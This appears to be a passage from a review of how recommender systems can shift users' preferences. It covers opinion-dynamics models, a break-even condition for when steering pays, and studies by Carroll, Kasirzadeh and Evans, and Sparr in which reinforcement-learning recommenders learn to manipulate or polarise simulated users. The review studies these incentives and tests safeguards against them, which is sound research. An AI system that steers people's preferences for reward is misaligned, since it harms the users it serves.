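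Some models build bias into users' feedback. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025), stronger confirmation bias makes users more likely to give positive feedback on items that match their preferences. A recommender that learns from this feedback would form an inaccurate estimate of users' tastes, even if those tastes stayed the same.

Dandekar and colleagues used their model to question the common explanation that polarisation comes from *homophily*, people's tendency to mix mainly with others like themselves. They measured disagreement as the sum of squared differences in opinion between connected people, weighted by the strength of each connection. They proved that DeGroot averaging never increases this sum, however strong the homophily. In a simple network of two groups, homophily combined with a bias of at least 1 does increase it. With a smaller bias, the groups either reach consensus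 or continue to disagree.

This measure counts very little disagreement between two camps with few connections between them, even when their opinions are far apart. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that a measure including every pair of people can rise under DeGroot averaging, but they prove that it can't under a related averaging rule. Averaging never moves anyone outside the group's initial range of opinions, so homophily alone can't produce new extremes.

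They then compared three simplified recommendation algorithms. One, which recommends the item with the highest relevance score for the user, always polarised people. The other two, which pick a random item that the user liked and recommend something similar, polarised people only if the people were biased. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect polarisation even when the update rule is the same.

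### Attraction nearby, repulsion far away

In the geometric model, any item more than 90 degrees from a person's taste repels her. *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior* (Jager and Amblard, 2004) uses a rule with a neutral zone. As Starnini and colleagues describe it, this rule adds a repulsion threshold to the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. Two people's opinions move closer together if they differ by less than the confidence bound, move further apart if they differ by more than the repulsion threshold, and stay the same if the difference is between the two.

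In the bounded-confidence example, six well-chosen films brought a viewer from 0.2 to 0.8, but she ignored a film at 0.8 if the service showed it first. If she also has a repulsion threshold of 0.5, that film pushes her away, because it is 0.6 from her position. She moves by half that distance, to −0.1, or to 0 if the scale stops there. The service then needs eight films to bring her to 0.8. A recommender that learns by trial and error would waste a showing on each such mistake and then need more films to reach its target.

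The rule itself doesn't stop people's opinions from moving apart forever, so the end of the scale matters. Starnini and colleagues list several remedies, such as resetting opinions to a fixed interval or making influence fade near its ends. In a simulation with strong repulsion, many people may end up exactly at the limit the modeller chose.

Polarisation is greatest when both the neutral zone and the confidence bound are narrow. The zone's width also affects how many groups can form. Without a neutral zone, Starnini and colleagues report, a population on a one-dimensional scale can end only in consensus or in two camps. They also describe a bounded-confidence model in which repulsive connections between some people can make the population easier for an outside signal to lead. Even with a small confidence bound, everyone eventually aligned with the signal, which doesn't happen in the standard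 model.

Jager and Amblard based their thresholds on social judgment theory, which divides positions into those a person accepts, rejects or is non-committal about. Stefanelli and Seidl (2014) explain in *Moderate and Polarized Opinions* that, under this theory, people may shift away from positions they reject, but non-committal positions are among those most likely to change their minds. The model's neutral zone therefore fits the theory poorly, because positions in that zone don't change people's opinions at all.

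### Symmetry, length and opposites

The geometric rule assumes that disliked items push viewers away as strongly as liked items pull them closer. Experiments would have to show whether disliked content pushes people away at all, but even if it does, unequal strengths would change the result for a shared stream. Suppose η is 0.9 for liked items and 0.1 for disliked ones, and two viewers with exactly opposite tastes see a film that is 45 degrees from one of them. That viewer turns 17 degrees toward the film and the other turns only 3 degrees away from it, which leaves them about 165 degrees apart instead of 180. Two viewers with identical tastes would still react identically and stay together. With a varied stream of shared items, viewers could therefore remain in complete agreement but not in complete opposition.

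Opposed camps are more robust when people influence one another directly. Alidou, Baligács and colleagues (2024), in *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange*, ran simulations with the same strengths, 0.9 and 0.1. Their 100 people held opinions on four topics and met in random pairs. After 2,800 meetings they had formed two opposed camps, and over 1,000 runs the camps were usually about equal in size. Once the camps are exactly opposite, people meet only their own view or its opposite, and neither changes their opinions. Films from many directions would keep shifting opinions in both camps.

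Alidou, Baligács and Hązła proved in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (2025) that, with equal strengths, polarisation occurs for any number of topics. The only exception is when the population starts out in groups whose opinions are at right angles to each other. The proof assumes that anyone can influence anyone else, so it doesn't cover social networks in which people hear only from their contacts. It also doesn't estimate how long polarisation takes, which makes it hard to apply to a service that people use for a few years.

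The models also keep every taste vector at length 1. Hązła and colleagues interpret this as a limited budget of importance, so someone who cares more about one topic must care less about the others. Suppose a viewer's taste is 0.2 for action films and 0.98 for musicals. After she watches six action films, with η at 0.5, her taste is 0.92 for action and 0.40 for musicals, although she hasn't seen any musicals. If she had started at −0.2 for action, her taste for musicals would also have fallen to 0.40, because her growing dislike of action films uses up the same budget. This may be reasonable for political attention, but it's an odd explanation for why someone would like musicals less.

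Without the rescaling, her taste vector would turn in the same way but also get longer. Her affinity for the action film would grow by half with every showing, from 0.2 to 2.3 after six and 665 after twenty, as in Jiang and colleagues' linear rule with a positive k. The service's reward would have no upper limit, so Dean and Morgenstern's comparison with a perfect score of 1 would no longer make sense. Hązła and colleagues suggest a compromise in which one extra coordinate represents unused budget, so people can have weak opinions about everything. They report that polarisation still seems to occur in variants like this.

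Finally, repulsion needs a definition of "away". In the *Doppelgänger Model* (2025), people repelled by an opinion move toward its opposite, the same number with the sign reversed, rather than directly away from it. Suppose someone at 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, is repelled by an opinion at 0.5. Moving directly away by a tenth of the gap between them would take her to 0.39. Moving a tenth of the way toward −0.5 would take her to 0.31. Moving toward the opposite keeps her on the scale, but it also means a view very close to her own can push her a long way.

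When the sign of an inner product determines whether content attracts or repels a user, the result depends on where the scale has its zero. A political scale usually has a neutral midpoint, but a scale for films may have no obvious one. Suppose a modeller scores action and romance from 0 to 1. A viewer is at 0.3 for action and 0.7 for romance, and a film is at 0.8 and 0.4. All four numbers are positive, so the inner product is positive and the film attracts her. No film could repel anyone on these scales, because no score is negative. If the modeller instead measures everything from the midpoint of 0.5, the viewer is at −0.2 and 0.2, the film is at 0.3 and −0.1, and the inner product is negative, so the film pushes her away.

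## When does steering a simulated user pay, and who decided that it should?

Drift, averaging, bounded-confidence and geometric rules all allow a recommender to change the preferences of at least some users. Moving a viewer from quiet dramas to action films means showing her some badly matched films along the way, and the service gains nothing from this if it could have served her equally well with dramas. Steering is worthwhile only if the service gains more from her later taste than from her present one, by enough to make up for those poor matches.

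### The break-even point

Suppose a service earns 1 per step if it leaves the user where she is. If it steers her, it earns 1 − c per step for k steps and then r per step from then on. A reward one step later counts for δ (delta) times as much as the same reward now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Staying is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Steering is worth

[(1 − c)(1 − δ^k) + r × δ^k] / (1 − δ)

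Steering is the better plan if the second total is larger than the first, which simplifies to

δ^k × (r − 1) > c × (1 − δ^k)

With δ = 0.9, k = 6 and c = 0.2, r must exceed about 1.18, which means the user must yield about 18% more reward after the move to make up for six steps at four fifths of the usual reward. If the service can satisfy every user state equally well, r is 1 and the left side is zero, so the service never gains from steering, however easily the user moves.

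The threshold depends heavily on patience and speed. With δ = 0.99, r needs to exceed only 1.01, but with δ = 0.5 it must exceed 13.6. If the move takes 22 steps instead of six, the threshold at δ = 0.9 rises from 1.18 to 2.83. A myopic policy has a δ of 0, so it never accepts a loss now for a gain later. The chance that a user will leave has the same effect as impatience. If she has a 10% chance of quitting after each step, a service that values all future minutes equally should still plan with δ = 0.9.

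In the streaming example, a viewer at 0.4 watches a matching film for 84 minutes, and a viewer at 1.0 watches one for 120, so r is 1.43. When the service simply added up the minutes, showing her action films produced a net gain by the twenty-fifth evening. With δ = 0.9, it never does. A film at 0.5 loses 8.4 minutes tonight and moves her by 0.01, which adds 0.6 minutes to every later evening. Those gains have a discounted total of only 5.4 minutes, less than the loss, and no other sequence of films does better. If she moved half the distance to each film instead of a tenth, with the same reward, the film would add 3 minutes to every later evening, for a discounted total of 27, and steering would produce a net gain.

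If c is zero, the service loses nothing while steering the user. A myopic policy may then also move the user, since each step toward the more profitable taste is one of the best choices that evening.

### Four assumptions that make some users worth more

**A catalogue can suit some tastes better than others.** Suppose the films nearest to a viewer at 0.4 are at 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 minus the distance. Alternating between them keeps her near 0.4 and earns about 0.8 each time. Repeating one of them draws her to it and soon earns nearly 1, so r is about 1.25 and no reward is lost along the way. The two-stance catalogue in Davidson and Ye's simulation had a similar effect. It had videos only at the extremes, and users ended up there.

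**Extreme users who click more.** The neutral reader in the news service of Rossi and colleagues starts by clicking on half the articles. If her innate opinion and the articles have equal weight, the click-following policy holds her opinion at about 0.45 to one side of neutral, where she clicks on 70%. So r is about 1.4, and again the service gives up nothing to move her. Rossi and colleagues took their click formula from an earlier definition of a biased user, and they defend it by pointing to common-sense properties, such as people's preference for articles closer to their own opinion. But when the catalogue has no neutral articles, that preference alone makes extreme readers more valuable.

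**Inner products with no limit on length.** Many models calculate engagement as the inner product of the user's vector and the item's. If the user's vector doubles in length, her engagement with the same item doubles, although her taste still points in the same direction. The effect is larger when the user has a single opinion. Engagement with a matching item is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for a user at 0.4 and 0.64 for a user at 0.8, so r is 4. The user at 0.8 would engage more with an item at 1, for an engagement of 0.8, than with the item that matches her opinion. Dean and Morgenstern use unit-length vectors, which prevent engagement from growing with vector length.

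**Users who become more predictable.** People don't always choose what suits them best. If people with certain tastes do so more consistently, a service gets more engagement from them with the same list of items. Carroll and colleagues assumed this in their main experiment.

Any of these assumptions might be true of a real service, but in a simulation the modeller decides whether they hold, often through a formula chosen for convenience. Multiplying vectors, for example, is a standard way to predict ratings and causes no problem when tastes are fixed. When tastes can change, the same formula can make steering *profitable by construction*, meaning that the modeller's choice of update rule and reward already implies that steering increases the reward.

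### The condition applied to each update rule

The middle column of the table assumes that the reward depends only on how close the item is to the user's taste, that the catalogue has a perfect match for every taste, and that each user gets her own items. The last column gives an assumption under which steering yields strictly more reward than not steering. The figures come from the earlier examples for each rule.

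| Update rule | Equal service for every taste | What makes steering strictly profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Drift toward consumed items | A loss, because r = 1 and mismatched items cost something | Some tastes earn more, and the user moves quickly enough for the service's δ |
| DeGroot averaging | A loss, as under drift | Everyone has to see the same item, so agreement makes users easier to serve |
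| Friedkin–Johnsen | A larger loss: r = 0.64 with α = 0.3, because only mismatched films hold the viewer in place | Watch time rises with her position and her innate opinion is weak: r = 0.75 with α = 0.3, but 1.18 with α = 0.1 |
| Bounded confidence | A small loss, because every film on the way is close to her taste | The later taste earns more and the catalogue has no gaps: r = 1.5 in the six-film example |
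| Geometric, with vectors of length 1 | Near indifference over a long period, because any liked item soon earns almost 1 | No film matches her exactly: r = 1.15 if the nearest films are 30 degrees away on either side |

Jiang and colleagues' self-reinforcing interests don't fit the middle column, because the rule itself makes some users more likely to click. Raising a user's interest score for an item from 1 to 3 gives an r of 1.3. Showing her favourite items raises those scores and also gets the most clicks now, so a recommender doesn't need to plan ahead to benefit from the higher scores.

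In the geometric model, steering the viewer loses little only if the service is patient. For the film that scored 0.2 at first, the loss over 1,000 showings was only 0.3%. With δ = 0.9, the loss is 26% of what the service could earn, so an impatient service would rather show her something she already likes.

A trained policy may move its users because steering them earns the service more than leaving them alone, or it may move them even though the service earns the same either way. If steering earns more, better training makes it more likely, and a penalty has to be larger than the gain to prevent it. If both earn the same, chance events in training may decide where users end up, and even a tiny penalty for moving them would make leaving them alone the better policy. A simulation in which users move a long way doesn't distinguish these cases unless the researcher also reports what the service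 would have earned by leaving them alone.

### Making users easier to predict

The users in Carroll and colleagues' experiment partly choose their own preferences, following a theory that Douglas Bernheim and co-authors published in 2021. At each step, a user sees a slate, a mix of content types. She expects later slates to look similar but more lopsided, because the model cubes the share of each type. If she sees 60% of one type and 40% of another, she expects 77% and 23% in future. She then adopts a new taste, with some randomness, and tends toward tastes that the expected content would satisfy. The model weights engagement under her present taste at 0.9 and engagement under the new one at 0.1. The content she sees can therefore change her taste even if she doesn't choose that content.

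Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste and the item she chooses, and the catalogue covers the circle of possible tastes evenly. If nothing else varied, every taste would produce the same engagement, r would be 1, and steering would never be worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues broke this symmetry with a predictability parameter that has two peaks, 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. We can calculate the effect on the reward from their choice formula. Suppose the service centres a slate on the user's taste with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, the spread that the trained recommenders used. Her average engagement is then 0.74 at a predictability of 1 and 0.89 at 4. Moving a user from the first peak to the second therefore gives an r of about 1.2.

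The users start at around 130 degrees, much closer to the lower peak. When a recommender showed them random content, their tastes tended to drift toward that peak. The long-horizon policy, trained by reinforcement learning with δ = 0.99, moved their tastes to the higher peak. The myopic policy, trained the same way but with δ = 0, had a weaker effect.

The researchers scored the items that users chose by the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They call the changes in taste under random recommendations "natural" preference shifts. They also trained two policies on the sum of the three scores, so that both were penalized for moving users away from their initial or natural tastes.

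| Policy | Engagement at the time | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead produced 31% more engagement than the myopic policy. The score of −0.08 means that the items users chose had, on balance, no match with their initial tastes. The penalty kept users much closer to those tastes, but it also cut the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%, to below that of the myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight. A company that cared only about engagement would have done better with the myopic policy than with the penalised one.

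The penalised long-horizon policy also had the highest total across the three scores, 16.05 against 6.33 without the penalty. The policy was trained to raise that total, so the result shows that the training worked but leaves open whether the total is a good measure of what users want. Carroll and colleagues warn that they wouldn't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same problem with rewards based on a model of a user's original tastes. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own, a service that relies on the old model will keep showing them very little of it. Comparing users with what they would have become under random recommendations avoids part of this problem, but it treats random recommendations as if they had no influence.

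A real company couldn't look up its users' true tastes to calculate the penalty, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices and used it in place of the users. When tested on the simulated users, policies trained on this model behaved much like those trained on the users directly. The total was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the policies correctly but underestimated manipulation. It gave the unpenalised long-horizon policy a score of 1.28 by initial tastes, when the true score was −0.08.

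Because Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up to bring out manipulation, the gap between 7.49 and 5.71 depends on the two peaks they picked. It would be useful to compare this with a run where predictability is the same everywhere. If users moved in that run, it would have to be a side effect, because steering them could bring no benefit.

### Showing people the other side

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the recommendation problem as a causal diagram. If a path runs from a recommendation through the user's preferences to a later reward, they say the system has an *instrumental control incentive* over those preferences. It has an *instrumental goal* of changing them only if a particular change would also increase its expected reward. The path corresponds to a user whose preferences the system can change, and the increase in reward corresponds to the break-even condition.

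They argue that practically all leading recommenders based on reinforcement learning can learn user tampering. The diagram only partly supports this. Almost any recommender whose users can change has the path it shows, but whether changing them would increase the recommender's reward depends on numbers that aren't in the diagram.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click, with δ = 0.999. Each user has a click probability for each source. For the "strong left" user, these are 0.4 for left-wing, 0.1 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing articles. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability cannot exceed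 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule, a simple form of repulsion, on research into social media users who saw opposing views.

Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the service shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. If it starts with seven right-wing articles, it can expect only 0.7 clicks from them, but her probability of clicking on left-wing articles reaches 0.75. The remaining 23 articles then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of 18. Here c is high, at 0.75, but r is almost 1.9. Even with a factor of 1.03, starting with one right-wing article would increase the expected total, because the service would lose 0.3 clicks on that article and gain about 0.35 over the next 29.

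Steering easily benefits the service because, under the rule, no recommendation can make a user less valuable, so r can never fall below 1. Opposing articles never make users leave, make them less likely to click on anything, or bring them closer to the other side.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each possible action. They used its simplest version because it provably converges on the best policy. With left-wing users, the trained policy used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones after that. With right-wing users, the order was reversed. The same pattern appeared with users who were not in the training set, such as one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

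The centrist user serves as a control. The polarisation rule doesn't apply to her, so the recommender can't change her preferences, and it mostly showed her the centrist articles she already preferred. This result makes it much less likely that the changes of direction with other users were an accident of training.

The trained policy had only a small advantage over simpler policies. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then recommends only the source with the best click rate. The two policies earned similar rewards. They conclude that safer policies can do about as well, and find it more worrying that training still produced the unsafe one every time.

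However, the simpler policy shows a left-wing user about three right-wing articles during its random phase, so it also benefits from polarising her. With a factor of 1.1, those three articles would raise the strong-left user's click probability from 0.4 to 0.53. Measuring the benefit of steering would require a policy that never shows her an opposing article after identifying her side.

### One kind of user, three rewards

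Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, takes up the idea of user tampering and examines what would happen if someone designed a recommender to manipulate people on purpose. It keeps the update rule the same and changes only the reward, so it directly tests how much the reward matters.

Each user has a political belief between −1 and 1. If d is the position of an article minus the user's belief, the change in belief is proportional to

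d × (1 − d²)

Articles less than 1 away from a user's belief attract her, and articles more than 1 away repel her. An article 0.5 ahead of her belief pulls her forward with a strength of 0.375, while one 1.5 ahead pushes her back with a strength of 1.875. Three other factors scale the change. Some users are more malleable than others, users who have clicked more are easier to influence, and movement toward an extreme slows as users approach it. Users who don't get enough articles they want to click on may leave the platform.

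The probability of a click depends on how far the article is from the user's belief, not on where that belief lies on the scale. A service that earns the same for every click can therefore earn about as much from a user anywhere on the scale. This puts r close to 1, and the break-even condition then implies that the service will have little reason to steer.

Sparr trained three recommenders with deep Q-learning. The first received a reward of 1 for every click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles, and the third only for clicks on centrist, lean-left or lean-right articles. All three lost 1 if the user left. The table also shows random recommendations and a hand-written policy that samples different articles before settling on the most successful type.

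| Recommender | Clicks per recommendation | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 100% |
| Hand-written | 0.61 | 20% |
| Trained, all clicks count | 0.60 | 15% |
| Trained, only extreme clicks count | 0.59 | 18% |
| Trained, only moderate clicks count | 0.51 | 23% |

As the condition predicts, the recommender that earned the same for every click changed beliefs only slightly on average. Users gathered around two moderate positions, at about −0.5 and 0.25, near the peaks of the initial distribution. The recommender didn't recommend far-left or far-right articles, so it lost some clicks from the most extreme users.

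The recommender that earned points only for clicks on extreme articles moved most users to about −0.8 or 0.8. It first showed users who leaned slightly to one side several mild articles, which they were likely to click on and which made them easier to influence. Then it switched to extreme ones. It did worst with centrists, about half of whom quit. The recommender that earned points only for clicks on moderate articles moved users toward the center, with large groups at about −0.25 and 0.25. It started far-right users on right-wing articles and introduced milder ones once the users were likely to click on them.

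The users followed the same rules in all three cases, so the different results came from the reward. Sparr states that the incentives were "purposefully designed to encourage the manipulation of users". That recommender was rewarded only for clicks on extreme articles, which users in the middle rarely click on, so it could increase its reward by steering them toward an extreme.

Deliberately polarising users reduced clicks by about 2% compared with the recommender that counted all clicks equally, and depolarising them reduced clicks by 15%. Sparr suggests that depolarising was harder because it could use only attraction, while polarising could also use repulsion. The 2% difference is small enough that it might disappear if the recommenders were trained again. Under these assumptions, an owner with political aims could polarise a population and lose very few clicks, though a company interested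 only in clicks would have no reason to do it.

### Changing how much engagement counts

More recent work varies the weight on engagement. In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) return to their earlier model, in which engagement is opinion multiplied by item and the catalogue has no limits. They add a penalty for showing people items far from their current opinions.

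If all users and topics have the same weights, the rewards are sure to favour bounded opinions when

m + q > (e + 2q)² / [4 × (s + q)]

Here e is the weight on engagement, m is the combined weight of the penalties for polarisation and for moving users, s is the penalty for strong recommendations, and q is the new penalty for mismatched items.

If m and s are both 1, the limit on e stays at 2 however large q is, because the mismatch is zero when the item equals the user's opinion x. The platform's net cost at that point is x² × (m + s − e), which is negative once e exceeds 2 and falls further as user and item become more extreme together. If m is 0.5 and s is 2, a q of 1 raises the limit on e only from 2 to 2.24. Requiring recommendations to stay close to what people already think therefore does little to limit the reward for extremity.

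Outside the safe range, opinions may again grow without limit, or there may be no best policy. Mariano and Frasca also describe a failure in which opinions grow in a direction that doesn't affect the reward, so the best policy does nothing to stop them. They recommend choosing weights that satisfy the condition, because otherwise the designer has to impose stability as a separate requirement.

*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) again uses the agreement between opinion and item as a stand-in for engagement, and weighs it against similar penalties. Changing the weights shows how strong the penalties need to be if engagement has this form, but not whether people with extreme opinions really engage more. Testing that requires changing the engagement formula itself, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did in part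 by giving some users a preference for nearby items.

In other simulations, the modellers write the recommendation rule themselves. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a 2026 overview, includes an example with two groups of users whose initial opinions differ slightly. The example assumes that a recommender designed for engagement will show people content aligned with their opinions, and this pushes them to extremes. In 200 simulated trials, adding random content weakened the effect but also reduced engagement. Because the rule was chosen in advance, the example shows what aligned content does to these users, but not whether a recommender would benefit from their becoming extreme.

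### What a built-in incentive can test

There is good evidence that ordinary training methods can discover manipulation when it increases reward. Simple Q-learning, deep Q-learning and the policy-gradient method used by Carroll and colleagues each found the steering strategy that researchers had made rewarding in their simulations. Training could have missed it, because the policy has to accept lower reward at first and can't observe the user's taste directly.

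Testing a safeguard also requires giving the policy an incentive to steer. If steering lowered its reward, the policy would leave users alone with or without a penalty, and comparing the two cases wouldn't show whether the penalty works. Carroll and colleagues could only tell that their penalty worked because the unpenalised policy shifted users' preferences so far.

Such experiments can't show whether real platforms face the same incentive, or how often. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their simulation is more informative about whether tampering can happen than about how it would appear in a real setting, and they suggest longer sessions, more sources and more realistic effects on users. In *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, a talk given after the main experiment, Carroll (2023) still treated it as an open question whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people and whether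 real systems would act on the incentive to do so.

To apply the break-even condition, a platform would have to measure how quickly people change (k), how much engagement the service loses in the meantime (c), and how much more the same person would watch after her taste had changed (r). The value of r is harder to find than the other two. A company's records might show that people with extreme tastes watch twice as much as others, but those people may have been heavy viewers before their tastes became extreme.

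## Does repeated exposure make people like things more?

Under the drift rule, γ determines how quickly a recommender can change a user's preferences. The main psychological argument for the rule is the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things more as they become familiar with them. Psychologists have studied this effect in hundreds of experiments, but few of them involved anything like a film or a news article.

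### Nonsense words and yearbook photographs

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, set the pattern for later research. He told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words, then showed them nonsense words on cards for about two seconds at a time. Each person saw twelve words 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, with two words at each frequency. The participants then guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. Zajonc varied which words each group saw most often, so that pleasant-sounding words wouldn't skew the results. For all twelve words, people who had seen the word at least five times rated it higher than people who had seen it twice or less.

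Words also become easier to pronounce with practice, which might have explained the result. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only had to look at, and found the effect for 11 of the 12 characters. He also found it for 9 of 12 photographs of men from a university yearbook.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from 1 to 5 showings added about as much as going from 5 to 25. The drift rule can produce nearly the same pattern. With γ at 0.155, a user covers just over 41% of her original distance from an item between the 1st and 5th showings, and just over 41% between the 5th and 25th. Beyond 25 showings the two formulas disagree, because the logarithm predicts the same gain again by the 125th, while under the drift rule the user has less than 2% of the distance left to cover.

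Other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. Zajonc thought this unsurprising, since people have already seen such words perhaps a thousand times. If liking grows with the logarithm of exposure, ten more showings of a word seen 1,000 times add about 1/240 as much liking as ten more showings of a word seen once. Similarly, watching a few more action films may barely change how much someone likes them if they have watched them since childhood.

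### How large is the effect, and when does it reverse?

Robert Bornstein combined two decades of these studies in a 1989 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Squaring that correlation shows that exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. The effect was moderate when experimenters mixed many stimuli in one presentation. Bornstein found no significant effect when they repeated a single stimulus alone, as Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) point out in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*. A service that keeps recommending one favourite item is closer to the single-stimulus condition.

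In 2017, Matthew Montoya and colleagues fitted 268 curves to data from 81 articles. On average, liking rose with exposure, then levelled off and fell. Mrkva and Van Boven, citing this work, put the turning point at about 60 exposures in typical experiments. Montoya's team found this rise and fall whether different stimuli were mixed together or a single one was repeated, which is hard to reconcile with Bornstein's result. For sounds, the fitted curve instead fell and then rose.

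In their first experiment, Mrkva and Van Boven showed 100 people Turkish words, Chinese characters and fragments of an abstract painting. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was −0.28 for items that people hadn't seen, 0.05 for items shown three times and 0.30 for items shown nine times. The first three showings therefore added about 0.11 points each, and the next six added about 0.04 each.

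If liking is a linear function of distance, the drift rule with a γ of about 0.2 reproduces these figures, but the fitted ratings level off at about 0.4 on a scale that goes up to 3. Under the rule, enough exposure moves a user's preferences to the item's position, where she likes it as much as she can like anything, whereas the people in this experiment seem to have been heading for only mild approval.

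The drift rule also predicts that people will like an item less if they see other items more often, because this leaves less weight for the item in the user's state. A later experiment in the same series supports this prediction. People who saw every item once gave an average rating of 0.36. When an item appeared once but others in the slideshow appeared three or nine times, its average rating was −0.04. People may also have been comparing the items with one another when rating them, in which case their tastes need not have changed.

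Some attempts to find the effect have failed. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a team that found no exposure effect for faces. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone from a face alone.

### From slideshows to streaming services

Experimenters choose brief, meaningless stimuli because people have no previous experience of them. Viewers of a streaming service, in contrast, choose what they watch, already know the genre, spend two hours on a film and rarely watch it more than a couple of times. News articles make claims that a reader may reject, and seeing the article again gives the reader no new reason to accept them.

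Repeated exposure can therefore change someone's taste in films only if liking spreads from the films she has seen to similar ones. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) found that people who had studied strings of letters generated by hidden rules later preferred new strings that followed the same rules. This supports the idea of moving a user through a space of similar items, but two thrillers are similar in a much looser sense than two letter strings.

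Experiments with products somewhat more closely resemble an online catalogue. Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield (2013), in *The mere exposure effect for consumer products*, invented plausible products that nobody had seen before. Their attractiveness ratings rose linearly with the number of showings. The ratings rose more steeply when the setting suggested that the makers had paid little attention to design than when it emphasized the product's appearance.

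According to *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, ratings rose by about 0.2 points per showing on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure was conspicuous. A product rated in the middle of the scale would reach the top in 15 showings at the faster rate and 100 at the slower one, so at least the faster rise would soon have to level off.

A viewer probably gives little attention to a poster she scrolls past, but she gives a lot to a film she has chosen. If the product results also apply to posters, a single glance at one might change how much she likes its look more than a second careful inspection would. That wouldn't mean she'd like the film more. Curmei and colleagues suggest letting γ vary with context, for instance by raising it when someone is listening to music in the background.

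Stafford (2012) tested more than 200 people with logos for products that companies had never launched. People preferred logos they had seen before, and the preference was stronger for those they recognised. The thesis *Examining the mere exposure effect in a marketing context* describes the existing findings in marketing as limited and often equivocal.

### Hearing a song forty times

Music offers the most direct test outside the laboratory because people often replay songs. Zajonc describes a 1924 study in which teachers played jazz and classical records to students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for jazz didn't change. He considered such classroom studies weak evidence, partly because students often gave their opinions aloud and could influence one another.

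Chmiel and Schubert later reviewed a century of research on musical preference. They found that 50 of 57 studies fitted an inverted U, in which liking rises and then falls, or one segment of it. This is a generous test, because a study in which liking only rises or only falls also counts as a fit.

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for the curve in records from a streaming service. They followed 125,000 users who encountered at least one of 124 newly released tracks 40 times within two months. They counted a play as listening if it lasted at least 30 seconds. In the fitted curve, the probability of listening peaked at the twelfth exposure and then declined. For classic rock albums, which most users probably already knew, the probability fell from the start.

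The probability of listening rises very little before the peak. The published coefficients imply 78.9% at the second exposure, 79.5% at the twelfth and about 75% at the fortieth. Most of these users were probably fans already, since few other people would play a new track 40 times in two months. The curve is therefore better evidence of when fans tire of a song than of how new listeners come to like one.

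In a second study, *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) sorted pairs of users and new songs on Deezer by how often the user eventually encountered the song. In every group, users played about 62% of songs nearly to the end at the first exposure. This share then declined among pairs with 5 to 16 exposures, but among those with 17 or more it rose before falling, and it rose highest in the group with the most exposures. However, people who come to love a song play it more often, so sorting by eventual exposures would place pairs with rising interest in the high-exposure groups even if something other than repetition had caused the rise.

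Sguerra and colleagues also criticise the drift rule directly. Under that rule, a Beatles fan who discovers the Rolling Stones moves away from the Beatles, although many people like both. Their own model, Ex2Vec, leaves the user's general taste where it is and shortens only her distance from the repeated song:

distance now = original distance − λ × (sum of the remaining effects of past plays)

The distance can't fall below zero, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly each play counts. Each play's effect fades with time, following a formula from memory research. At the decay rate usual in that research, a play from four days ago counts about half as much as one from yesterday, and a play from 100 days ago about a tenth as much. Interest is highest at an intermediate distance, so a song can become too familiar.

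A recommender would have much less power over an Ex2Vec user than over one whose tastes drift. It could make her fonder of a particular song for a while, but not of similar songs.

People can also tire of a song during a single hearing. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which enjoyment fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into a song. In another, three 15-second looks at a painting reduced people's happiness with it by about 12 points. They treat these results as evidence for hedonic adaptation, a separate rule in their framework, but a listener's ratings would reflect both hedonic adaptation and the effect of repeated exposure.

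### Things people dislike at first

Under the drift rule, an item far from the user's taste moves her taste the most, so showing her the items she likes least should increase her liking the most. Mrkva and Van Boven tested something close to this with 192 people. They told some participants that foreign words and characters had positive meanings and told others that they had negative ones. They also used English words such as "triumph" and "bankrupt".

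| Frequency compared with other words in the slideshow | Rating of positive words | Rating of negative words |
|---|---|---|
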